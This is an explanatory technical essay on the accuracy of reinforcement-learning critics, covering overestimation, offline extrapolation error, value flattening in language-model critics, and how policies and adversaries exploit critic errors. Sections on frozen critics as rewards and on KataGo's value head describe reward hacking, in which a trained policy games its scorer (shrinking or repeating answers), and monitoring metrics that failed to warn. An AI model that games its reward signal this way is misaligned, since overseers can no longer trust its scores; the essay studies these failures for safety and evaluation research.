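*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) objects to ensembles because critics disagree most about unfamiliar actions, which the agent may need to explore. It instead uses a single critic that predicts both an average and a spread. The spread comes from the randomness of one step and from changes in the policy, and the target subtracts a multiple of it. The paper still treats overestimation as systematic and attributes much of it to policies that selectively exploit small errors.

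Early in training, some overestimation can be useful, because it leads the agent to try actions and correct its estimates of them. Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, showed both the benefit and the drawback in a small environment. Targets based on the best next action approached the optimal values faster, but settled above them once the researchers added noise. Targets based on the policy's own action were slower but barely biased. Their method starts with the first kind of target and gradually moves to the second. It raised TD3's average score across ten simulated locomotion tasks from 493 to 740.

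The last stage of this schedule suits a critic used as evidence, because by then the designer needs accurate estimates of the current policy more than fast improvement. The designer could also keep the pessimistic critic for training and fit a separate one to the finished policy.

### Actions missing from the data

Exploration corrects overestimation only if the agent can try the actions it overestimates. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot try new actions. Suppose the corridor's records contain no step left from cell 2, and the network assigns that step a value of 5. Any recorded step from cell 3 to cell 2 then gets a target of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, although its true value is 0.73. The trained agent walks left onto the slope. An agent learning online would discover the error, but only by falling into the pit.

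Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They proved that Q-learning from a fixed dataset, with one stored number per state and action, finds the optimal values of an altered environment. In that environment, any action missing from the data ends the run and gives a reward equal to the critic's initial value for that action. If that value is high enough, the agent pursues the imaginary reward.

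In one test of DDPG on a simulated hopping robot, two agents learned from exactly the same data, but only one of them controlled the robot while the data was collected. The other performed far worse in every trial. In a second test, an agent learned from a million expert transitions and soon began to choose actions that the expert never took, while its value estimates grew without limit. The data contained no examples of those actions, so it could not correct the agent's overestimates of their value.

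*Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) points out that giving some transitions more weight cannot supply an action that is missing from the dataset. The algorithm must instead restrict the policy or lower the estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues restricted the policy to actions resembling those in the data. They proved that in deterministic environments with finitely many states and actions, a policy that stays entirely within the data has no extrapolation error.

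Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the estimates by adding a term to the training objective that pushes down the critic's high Q-values and pushes up those of recorded actions. If this penalty is large enough and the assumptions of their proof hold, the policy's estimated value stays below its true value. Implicit Q-learning, which Omura and colleagues also describe, trains only on recorded actions, so it doesn't need estimates for untried ones. It fits a value near the upper end of the recorded actions' Q-values by weighting underestimates more heavily than overestimates, for example nine times as much.

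All three remedies can make an agent reject a good action because nobody recorded it. If the records contain no emergency stops, a pessimistic critic may rate an emergency stop as poorly as a crash.

### Small TD errors and large value errors

Training logs usually report the TD error, and a small one might seem to rule out the biases described above. It doesn't. Let Δ(s) be the critic's estimate minus the true value. In a deterministic environment with a fixed deterministic policy, the true values cancel out of the TD error, which leaves

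δ = γΔ(s′) − Δ(s).

If the critic is 100 too high in every state, the TD error at γ = 0.99 is only −1. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) compares this critic with one whose errors are randomly +1 or −1. The second critic's TD errors also average about 1 in size, although its values are a hundred times more accurate. The bias of 59.4 derived earlier is even harder to detect from the TD error. Against correct targets it would produce a TD error of about 0.6 in size, but the algorithm's targets contain the inflated maximum, and against those the TD error averages zero.

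Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, on the states the policy visits, the average value error lies between 1/(1 + γ) and 1/(1 − γ) times the average size of the TD error. At γ = 0.99, an average TD error of 1 can therefore go with an average value error anywhere from 0.5 to 100. A TD error does guarantee a small value error if it is very small at all relevant states. To guarantee a value error within the 18.3 that the barrier theorem tolerates at H = 100, the TD error would have to stay below 0.18 everywhere.

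If the data lack even one transition that the policy would make, the guarantee disappears, and infinitely many wrong value functions have zero TD error on the whole dataset. The researchers tested what this means in practice by estimating the values of expert policies on five simulated robots. One method minimised the TD error directly and could adjust both sides of the equation. The other held the target fixed while it adjusted the estimate, as most deep reinforcement learning does. On the humanoid robot, with value errors given as a share of the average true value, the results were:

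| Data | Direct method: squared TD error | Direct method: value error | Fixed targets: squared TD error | Fixed targets: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the expert policy | 1.11 | 6% | 45.6 | 2% |
| 10% random actions, plus noise | 0.53 | 69% | 138 | 3% |
| 50% random actions, plus more noise | 0.07 | 63% | 484 | 10% |

As the data moved away from the expert's behaviour, the direct method's TD error fell to a sixteenth of its initial size while its value error rose tenfold. In the last row of the results, the other method's TD error was thousands of times larger than the direct method's, but its value error was much lower.

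Fujimoto and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two kinds of error for a single training method and data from the policy itself. A rising TD error can therefore still reveal a problem during training, but TD error can't show which of two critics trained by different methods is more accurate.

### Errors that every critic shares

Critics that learned separately should disagree where they lack data, but their disagreement does not reveal an error they all share. If critic i's estimate is the true value plus b plus nᵢ, where b is the shared error and nᵢ is that critic's own, then the difference between two critics' estimates is nᵢ − nⱼ, which does not include b. Averaging more critics reduces the individual errors but not b. For example, if b is 10 and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, ten critics differ from each other by about 1, but their average is still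 wrong by about 10.

Critics in an ensemble can make the same errors because they usually learn from the same stored experience and rewards, and often from the same targets. If a hazard is missing from the data, none of the critics is trained on it. They may happen to extrapolate differently there, in which case their disagreement would signal a problem, but networks of the same design may also extrapolate alike.

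*CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that disagreement between its two main critics cannot capture a fluctuation they share. It therefore sets a minimum level of uncertainty that applies even when the critics agree, and adds a separate critic to review the value of the chosen action. The review can lower an estimate but never raise it above the main critics' average. In a controlled test with artificial noise, the minimum level covered shared errors as well as independent ones. However, the size of the noise was known in that test, which is never the case for a real critic, and a reviewing critic trained on the same data can repeat the others' mistakes. The method achieved the highest average return in all twelve combinations of algorithm and task, but return does not measure shared error.

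### Good states and good actions

A critic can estimate the values of states fairly accurately and still be no use for choosing between actions. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, studied a trading game with a known solution. A broker takes orders from clients, one of whom has private information about future prices, and trades in the open market to manage the resulting inventory. They replaced the broker with an agent trained with PPO. When the other clients placed random orders, the agent's average payoff was −7.06, compared with 0.13 for the known solution.

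The researchers checked several possible causes. The reward matched the game's true objective, and at least in the version without random orders, the policy network could learn the right actions when given them directly. The critics also seemed good by a common measure, explaining about 93 percent of the variation in returns in a repetition of the experiment. They could distinguish states with high expected payoffs from states with low ones.

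The researchers then compared two trading speeds in each of 120 test states. On a scale from −100 to 100, one speed was 10 units above the policy's choice and the other was 10 units below. For each speed they simulated 32 continuations with the same random events, and checked whether the critic preferred the speed with the higher average return. It did in 51.7 percent of cases. In the 71 cases where the simulations showed a clear difference, it was right 49.3 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

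The two findings are compatible because states differ far more in value than nearby actions do. If returns have a standard deviation of 100, a critic that explains 93 percent of their variance still has a typical error of 26. The critic can therefore distinguish a state worth 200 from one worth 50, but its error can easily hide a difference of 1 between two actions. A safety filter has to accept some actions and reject others, so an engineer who wants to use a critic in one needs to test separately how well it ranks actions.

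The study covers one game and one training algorithm. With 71 clear cases, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the critics may have had slight skill. Wong and Campajola call poor ranking a plausible source of the agent's weak performance. They also added a shaping term to the reward, based on the exact optimal value function. This should have made good actions easier to recognise, but the payoff improved in only three of five training runs.

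## How accurate are the critics used to train language models?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, which is then added to the state. For mathematics problems, the reward is usually terminal, meaning it is 0 until the last token. It is then 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Designers normally leave out discounting, so γ = 1.

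The total reward of a run is then either 1 or 0, so the value is again a probability, this time of success:

V^π(s) = P(the answer will be judged correct, given the text so far).

An exact critic would also locate mistakes. Its value at any point is the average of its values after each token the model might write next, weighted by probability, so the value falls only when the model writes something worse than average. Suppose a model succeeds in 80 percent of runs from some point, but in only 10 percent after it writes a particular false equation. The value would drop from 0.8 to 0.1 at that equation, even if the resulting contradiction appeared a page later.

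Monte Carlo values are unusually easy to obtain for text, because an evaluator can restart the model from any partial answer. If an agent edits files or uses websites, the evaluator would also have to restore the files and websites to their earlier state.

### Why there is often no critic to inspect

Many reasoning models were trained without a critic. Wei, Pu and colleagues recount in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) that early training of language models with human feedback relied mostly on PPO, which uses a critic. After the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 achieved strong results with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use one, developers of open models largely abandoned critics.

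GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards instead of using a critic. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a credit of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. All tokens in an answer receive the same credit, and a group in which every answer succeeds or every answer fails has no effect on training. RLOO, a related method, also replaces the critic with average rewards. The group average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prompt's value, but training doesn't estimate the value of intermediate states or produce a network that an evaluator could later apply to a new prompt.

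Developers stopped using critics partly to save memory. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that, for a policy with 7 billion parameters, a value network and its optimiser take 112 gigabytes. Wei and colleagues also cite simpler code and unreliable value estimates as reasons. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) lists systems from DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax among those trained without a value network.

Critics have since come back into use for some long agent tasks. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that GRPO has to wait for the slowest run in each group, and that a complex environment often allows only one attempt per prompt. Their method, which uses a critic and a single run per prompt, was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Earlier GLM models used GRPO. According to *Top Agentic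 Performance, Low Cost*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, the developers switched because they had to divide long attempts into pieces, which made them hard to average. *T1* (2026), which trains an agent to work in a computer terminal, also uses a critic, which is separate from the policy and just as large.

Researchers still train language models both with and without critics. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with one run per prompt and no critic. Wei and colleagues compared PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO, which doesn't, in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally led when each update used few agent runs, while GRPO often caught up or overtook it with larger batches. On longer tasks, GRPO needed even larger batches to catch up.

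Even where a critic exists, it may not be usable after training. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026), training with a critic matched or exceeded a group-based method on mathematics. That critic can also receive the reference answer, which the policy never sees. Giving the critic the answer is legitimate during training, but there is usually no reference answer when someone gives the finished model a new problem.

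### Telling prompts apart and telling steps apart

Kazemnejad and colleagues used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and measured the value network's accuracy. They estimated the true value of each reasoning step from 256 continuations, with a standard error of at most 0.03. The network's estimates were biased, and it often gave high values to nearly hopeless states and low values to promising ones. The share of its estimates within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to 65 percent over training. Averaging nine continuations instead put 70 to 90 percent of estimates within that range.

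They also sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the value network gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than chance, which is 20 percent. Some of these comparisons are hard for any method because most steps barely change the probability of success. Even so, the estimates from continuations identified the best step with high accuracy throughout training.

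The network had looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70 to 90 percent of the variance in returns. Wong and Campajola's trading critics also combined high explained variance with chance-level ranking. In language models, differences in prompt difficulty can be enough to produce this combination. Suppose a model solves half of its prompts 95 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent of the time. Rewards have a variance of 0.25 overall, but only 0.0475 within each half. A critic that outputs 0.95 for every state of an easy prompt and 0.05 for every state of a hard one explains 81 percent of the variance, although its estimate never changes while the model writes.

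Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, found critics that behave much like this. They built a benchmark of partial answers with Monte Carlo values and trained a PPO critic on runs from a fixed policy. The critic's estimates clustered around the average reward for the prompt. On about 5,000 states from mathematics problems that it had not trained on, its mean error was 0.161, against 0.164 for the prompt average. On science questions, it was slightly worse than the prompt average, at 0.220 against 0.215. Training and testing on the same mathematics data lowered its error only to 0.152.

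Part of these errors comes from the benchmark, which estimates each state's value from only 20 continuations. Where the true value is 0.5, even an exact critic would show a mean error of about 0.09. But on the same mathematics states, a simple alternative had a lower error than the critic, 0.136, by averaging the rewards of all runs that had produced the same numbers so far. The states therefore contained usable information that the critic had missed.

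Policies can still improve with such a critic. If each token's credit is the final reward minus the critic's value for the state, an error in that value shifts the credit of every possible next token equally. Because the probabilities of those tokens add up to 1, the shift makes training noisier but doesn't change the expected update.

### Value flattening

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026), Li, Yan and colleagues examined how values change within a single answer. They estimated the true value at 19 intermediate points in each of 64 answers from a 4-billion-parameter model, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. The true values often jumped from one point to the next, while the critic's estimates barely changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues call this value flattening.

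The same thing happened in FrozenLake, a simulated maze in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. With the same training settings, critics for larger mazes gave less accurate values that differed less from cell to cell.

One of the causes that Li and colleagues propose follows from the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Let an answer have T tokens and a final reward R, and let v_t be the critic's estimate at token t. Standard training compares every estimate with the same R:

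loss = (1/T) Σ (v_t − R)².

Write v̄ for the average estimate over the answer, and split each error into (v_t − v̄) + (v̄ − R). Squaring this produces a cross term, 2(v_t − v̄)(v̄ − R). It adds up to zero over the answer, because deviations from an average cancel out. What remains is

loss = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)².

The first term depends only on the average estimate. The second is the variance of the estimates within the answer, which is zero only if they are all equal. Suppose an error halfway through an answer lowers the true value from 0.9 to 0.1, and the answer fails. A critic that outputs the true values at four evenly spaced tokens (0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1) has a loss of 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. A critic that outputs 0.5 throughout has a loss of 0.25, even though its estimate doesn't change after the error.

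Over many answers, however, the exact values still have the lowest loss. Suppose the error in the example occurs in one answer in nine, and the value rises to 1 in the others. The exact critic then has an average loss of 0.05, compared with 0.09 for a critic that always outputs 0.9. An ideal critic with unlimited data would therefore learn the same values with or without the variance term. In each update, though, the term pushes the critic towards flat values, and the differences between answers have to overcome this push.

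The other proposed cause, the similarity between neighbouring states, makes this harder. These states share almost all their text, and Li and colleagues found that the critic also represents them similarly. An update that raises the estimate at one token therefore tends to raise the estimates at nearby tokens. When every token contributes to the loss, thousands of nearly identical updates move the values across the whole answer together.

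One remedy is to train the critic on only three states per answer, at 30, 60 and 90 percent of its length, with a fourth near the end of long answers. This lowered the mean squared error of the critic's values at the first three points by 36, 11 and 21 percent. The typical size of an error fell by about 20, 6 and 11 percent, so most of the error remained. The policy benefited more clearly, as its average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6 to 45.6 percent.

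The spacing of the three states seems to matter as well as their number. When Li and colleagues placed them at random, the policy reached 36.6 percent, slightly below standard PPO. Random placement restricts the variance term to three states too, so this term alone can't account for the improvement.

In the same study, the critic's average value for an answer became better at separating correct answers from wrong ones during standard PPO training, while its values varied less within each answer. An evaluator who looked only at finished answers would have concluded that the critic was improving.

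### Missing the step where a run goes wrong

*TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) gives an example of what a flat critic can miss. While solving a trigonometric equation, a model correctly wrote that sin²x = 0, then wrongly claimed that the only solution was x = 0. Monte Carlo continuations showed that this claim reduced the probability of success by 0.992, from nearly 1 to nearly 0, but the PPO critic's value rose by 0.036.

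Across a larger sample, the critic's value moved in the same direction as the Monte Carlo value 50.3 percent of the time at the first checkpoint, about the same as chance, and 45.9 percent at the last, slightly below chance.

The paper's remedy is based on Bayes' rule and treats each new token as evidence about whether the run will succeed. Each token multiplies the odds of success by how likely it is in runs that succeed, divided by how likely it is in runs that fail. For example, a value of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. A token that is four times as likely in failing runs lowers the odds to 1 to 1, which is a value of 0.5. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so the modified critic outputs one number per token, adds them up, and converts the sum back into a probability.

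To isolate the effect, the researchers trained different critics for the same fixed policy and counted how often each one's value moved in the right direction:

| Critic | All measured changes | Changes that stand out from sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Standard, cross-entropy loss | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| Cumulative, cross-entropy loss | 52.7% | 53.9% |

The advantage over standard PPO was larger when the critic and policy trained together, at 4 to 7 percentage points over the last four checkpoints. Sampling noise keeps even an exact critic below 100 percent on this test, but 54 percent is still far too low for anyone to rely on a single drop. The method nevertheless raised the policy's average accuracy on mathematics by 8.4 points.

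In preliminary experiments, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*) found that a critic's value fell when the model noticed a contradiction, resorted to guessing, or used up its token budget without much progress. It did not fall at the earlier error that had led to the contradiction. They attribute this to the training objective, which has the critic predict the success of the final answer rather than the correctness of each step.

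That explanation covers only some cases. If a model nearly always catches a certain kind of slip, making one hardly changes its probability of success, so even an exact value would stay nearly level. The two examples from Wu and colleagues have no Monte Carlo values, so they don't show whether the slip was harmless or the critic failed. The trigonometric example does, because the probability of success collapsed.

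In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar delay, which they call the tail effect. In the answers they plotted, the critic separated correct from incorrect reasoning only near the end. They replaced it with a critic that is given only the prompt and predicts how often the policy will solve it. On 200 prompts set aside for testing, its predictions rose with the measured success rates, and a critic with 1.5 billion parameters was enough to train a policy with 7 billion.

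A token-level critic can be quite accurate at the end of an answer. On 100 hard competition problems, the critic of Wu and colleagues had a calibration error (the gap between predicted and actual success rates) of 0.061 at the final token, compared with 0.160 for GPT-5's stated confidence. Another frozen critic scored answers well enough to serve as the reward for further training. But the calibration error of Wu and colleagues' critic rose to 0.665 on factual questions, which were not part of its training. The policy answered only 3 percent of these questions correctly, so the critic was giving high values to answers that were almost all wrong.

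Flat values can be avoided. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trains a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a number. In one published example, this critic's value fell from 0.6 to 0.1 at the step where the model wrongly rejected a valid solution, while an ordinary critic's values were misleading. One example doesn't show how often this works, and writing out the reasoning requires more compute for each estimate.

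*CaPtain* (2026) provides stronger evidence from another setting, where a language model writes code to control a simulated robot. The critic receives the physical state from the simulator instead of the text. It gave a successful run a higher value than a failed one 97 percent of the time, and 90 percent of the time when both runs had started from the same state. For runs with the same starting state, accuracy was only 77 percent before the robot had grasped the object. Giving the critic counts of the agent's own calls raised this to 86 percent, but mainly because the counts showed how much time had passed.

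The comparison between runs with the same start is important for a critic meant to serve as a warning signal. In the example of the model that solves half of its prompts 95 percent of the time and the rest 5 percent of the time, the critic never changes its estimate during an answer. An alarm that sounds when this estimate is below 0.5 catches 95 percent of all failures and sounds on only 5 percent of successful runs. But it sounds at the first token or not at all, and it misses every failure on an easy prompt. Easy prompts may be the tasks that people leave to an agent without supervision. If a coding agent deletes the only copy of a file during a routine job, this critic's estimate stays at 0.95.

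The accuracy measurements for text critics come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics. The critics of much larger agents may follow individual steps more closely, but this has to be tested on runs of the same task, because a critic can score well across different tasks by recognising which ones are hard.

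## What happens when a policy or an opponent exploits the critic's errors?

The accuracy measurements so far compared critics with true values on states that a policy happened to visit. They are much weaker evidence about a critic once a policy or an opponent selects states for their high values. Suppose a critic scores plans from 0 to 100 and is exact except on one plan in 10,000, which is disastrous but scores 100. No other plan scores above 95. The critic's average error is about 0.01 points, and an evaluator who tests 1,000 random plans has a 90 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. But an agent that takes the highest-scoring plan is more likely to choose a disastrous one the more plans it compares. The chance is 0.1 percent with 10 plans, about 10 percent with 1,000, and nearly 100 percent with 100,000.

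The same selection inflates the targets of Q-learning, but there the inflation is a by-product of training, and fresh experience can correct it. A policy trained against a fixed critic, or an opponent who studies one, keeps searching for the critic's errors. A policy hacks a critic when it raises the critic's score without raising the quantity the score is supposed to estimate. The policy need not intend this, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

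Random error alone would make the gains smaller than they look but would not make the outcome worse. If true quality and the critic's error are independent and follow bell curves of equal spread, on average half of any gain in score is real, however strongly the agent selects for high scores. Quality falls only when the search reaches plans where higher scores go with lower quality, such as the disastrous plans in the example.

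### The earlier case of reward models

The best-known measurements of such a fall concern reward models, networks that score finished answers and usually learn from human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton let a large reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, and watched what happened to the large model's score. They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting policy. When they sampled many answers and kept the one that a small model scored highest, the large model's score changed by approximately

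d(α − βd).

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how fast the small model's errors cancel that improvement. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, while the small model's score keeps rising. For reinforcement learning, the fitted formula was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models delayed the fall.

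Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because the models share some errors. In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues reported that response quality also rises and then falls with further optimization in methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

At the last token of an answer, a reward model and a critic both estimate whether the answer is good, so a critic can be reused as the reward after it has served its usual purpose.

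### A frozen critic as the only reward

*Unlocking the Critic* did this with a 4-billion-parameter language model that solves mathematics problems. The researchers first trained the model with PPO for 800 steps, using an automatic checker that compared about 563,000 answers with the correct ones. They then froze the critic and continued to train the policy, using the critic's value at the last token as the reward instead of the checker.

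The critic was good by the usual standard, AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Its AUC was 0.96 on answers from the trained policy. Some of that came from distinguishing hard problems from easy ones, but the AUC was still 0.84 among attempts at the same problem, compared with 0.58 for a rule that always prefers the shorter attempt.

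The critic's errors were related to answer length. Its average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of answers to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit. Most of this drop was justified, because accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.14 over the same range. But among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower, with a correlation of −0.43 between length and score. This bias does little harm if people only read the scores, but a policy trained on them can get higher scores by writing shorter answers, which is much easier than solving more problems.

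When the researchers used the raw score as the reward, the policy stopped reasoning, and its answers shrank by 73 percent within 100 steps. The average score went from 0.19 above the true share of correct answers to 0.70 above it. Accuracy on separate test problems had fallen 17 points by step 100 and 32 points by step 230. This run used an earlier policy and critic than the pair described above. With the later pair, the raw score shortened answers by 35 percent in 87 steps, so a critic that ranked answers very well had the same weakness.

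An obvious fix is to measure the length bias and subtract it. The researchers estimated the bias by comparing answers of different lengths separately among correct answers and among wrong ones, so that the correction would keep the part of the trend that reflects correctness. They then trained four policies on the continuous score with different amounts of correction. The table gives each policy's accuracy on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2026, where the starting policy scored 21.2 percent. Correction strength is how much the correction typically varies among answers to the same problem, as a share of the score gap between correct and wrong answers.

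| Reward | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no correction | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% |
| Score, correction of 16% | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% |
| Score, correction of 34% | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% |
| Score, correction of 56% | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% |
| Yes-or-no threshold, mean of three runs | 25.7% | 21.2% | less than 13% either way |
| Automatic checker | 25.0% | 21.7% | about 0 |

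The policy shortened its answers when the score was corrected only a little and lengthened them when the correction was strong. With the most strongly corrected score, the policy reached the highest accuracy in the study, above that of the policy trained with the checker, and then fell to the lowest. Each evaluation covers only 240 answers, so the peaks are partly luck. Adjusting for picking the best of many evaluations lowers the highest peak from 29.2 to 25.7, which is still the highest in the study. The 13-point drop that followed is too large to be noise.

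Several measurements that a developer might monitor gave no warning of this loss. The average score stayed within 0.075 of the true share of correct answers on the training problems throughout, and the randomness of the policy's choices hardly changed. The critic's AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.932, which would still be considered excellent. But the number of times an answer repeated its own conclusion rose from about 2 to 68, and 97 percent of answers ended up running into the length limit. Accuracy fell as repetitions increased, with a correlation of −0.87, but the researchers found this by inspecting the answers afterwards. A developer who didn't know in advance which habit the policy would develop would not have known to count repetitions.

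None of these runs used the common penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty might have slowed the decline, but it would also have limited the gains.

### Why a yes-or-no reward held

The researchers recommend the version that converts the corrected score into a reward of 1 if it exceeds 0.5215 and 0 otherwise. They chose this threshold using 512 answers from the starting policy, so that the critic approved as many answers as the checker did. The two agreed on 93.4 percent of those answers.

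With a continuous reward, a policy that already answers correctly can still increase its reward by changing its style to raise its score from 0.8 to 0.9. If the reward depends only on whether the score passes a threshold, a change above that threshold adds nothing, so most of the incentive to lengthen or shorten answers disappears. The correction for length was still necessary. In a run with a threshold of 0.6 and no correction, answers became 20 percent shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by about 4 points. With both the threshold and the correction, answer length stayed within 13 percent of its starting value in three runs of 310 to 378 steps.

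A threshold leaves one kind of exploit open and increases the reward for it. Raising a wrong answer's score from 0.51 to 0.53 now earns the full reward of 1, whereas the continuous score would have added only 0.02. The runs show signs of this. At the start, the share of answers the critic approved was 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the share that were correct. By step 300, the gap had grown to between 4.5 and 5.4 points. Over the same period, the true share of correct answers on the training problems rose only from about 52 percent to 53 or 54 percent, so most of the increase in reward did not come from more correct answers.

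The critic's ranking of answers did not get measurably worse during these runs, but the best threshold changed, ranging from 0.33 to 0.64 in the healthy runs. A developer could remeasure it periodically, but that requires the checker the method is supposed to replace. Letting the checker reward a random half of the answers reduced the final gap to 1.3 points.

The study concludes that the frozen critic performs on par with the checker. On four sets of test problems, the policy trained with the critic averaged 41.1 percent and the one trained with the checker 41.8 percent. But the starting policy scored 40.0 percent, so 300 steps of training with either reward improved it by less than two points. The threshold prevented a collapse under this mild optimisation. It is unclear whether it would also prevent one in a run that changes the policy a great deal.

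### An offline test that gave the wrong answer

Long answers take a lot of compute to generate, so the researchers also asked whether the critic could reward answers that stop at 1,024 tokens. One way to test this is to cut existing long answers off at 1,024 tokens and check how well the critic's scores for the beginnings predict the results. Another way, which takes more compute, is to have the policy write new answers under the actual limit.

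| At a limit of 1,024 tokens | Long answers cut short | Answers written under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.55 | −0.49 |
| Share of approved answers that are correct | 88% | 21% |

Four out of five answers the critic approved were wrong, though it looks usable on the test that is easy to run. Its negative explained variance means it predicted results worse than a constant guess would have.

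The likely reason is that the critic had learned to estimate whether the policy would succeed if it kept writing. With room for 12,000 tokens, a promising beginning usually leads to a correct answer. Under the actual limit, only 0.7 percent of answers reached their end, so most promising beginnings were never completed. A value describes a policy under particular conditions, and the cut-off answers still came from the old conditions.

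A training run confirmed the result of the more resource-intensive test. From the first step, the critic's average score was about 0.4 above the true share of correct answers. The policy learned to finish more answers within the limit, which raised its success on the training problems from 5.5 to 19.3 percent, but its accuracy with a normal length limit fell from 49.1 to 39.1 percent. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, the method worked after the researchers refitted the correction and the threshold, even though half of the answers remained unfinished. The two tests agreed at limits of 5,120 tokens and above. The less resource-intensive test therefore failed only where the answers no longer resembled those from the critic's training, which is the case such a test is supposed to detect.

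### Near-certain victory in a lost game

In these runs, the pressure on the critic came from ordinary training, but an opponent trying to make the critic wrong can apply much more. The clearest experiments concern Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its liberties.

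KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, plays far better than any human. Its neural network has a policy head, which suggests moves, and a value head, a critic that estimates the probability of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations and uses the value head to assess the positions it reaches. It needs only around 100 visits per move to be superhuman, where the number of visits is roughly the number of positions it examines.

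In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The program could only place stones or pass, but it could query KataGo's network while training and planning its moves. Go programs normally learn by playing themselves, but this one learned only from its games against KataGo, so it didn't have to become good at Go in general.

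The first adversary trained this way won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. In each of 250 games, KataGo's value head put KataGo's probability of winning above 99.5 percent after its last move, but KataGo won only 3 of them. On average, its network predicted a win by about 134 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.

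A neural network can learn to assess such positions. The adversary used the same kind of network as KataGo but, unlike KataGo, had seen such games in training. Its value head predicted that the adversary would win 98.6 percent of these games, almost exactly the true rate of 98.8 percent.

The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The adversary lost every game against this version, so they trained another. The new adversary used 14 percent of KataGo's training compute and found a different weakness. It builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a closed ring. Then it surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. The new adversary also beat KataGo without the added rule:

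| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

A search of 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The adversary is a bad Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about beginner level. Since it loses to people KataGo would easily beat, it must beat KataGo by exploiting a specific error.

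Wang and colleagues also tracked the win probability that KataGo's value head estimated during these games. It typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games the estimate swung wildly before it settled on a loss. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed much more gradually. In two samples of 25 lost games, the last move that could have saved KataGo came on average 6 and 8 moves before the capture, so it was usually too late to save the game when KataGo's estimate collapsed.

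The barrier theorem of Tan and colleagues needs a bound on the critic's error at every state. In ordinary games, KataGo's value head is accurate enough to help it beat every human professional. But the value head's largest error is nearly 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an opponent can steer the game to a position where that error occurs.

### Why rings of stones?

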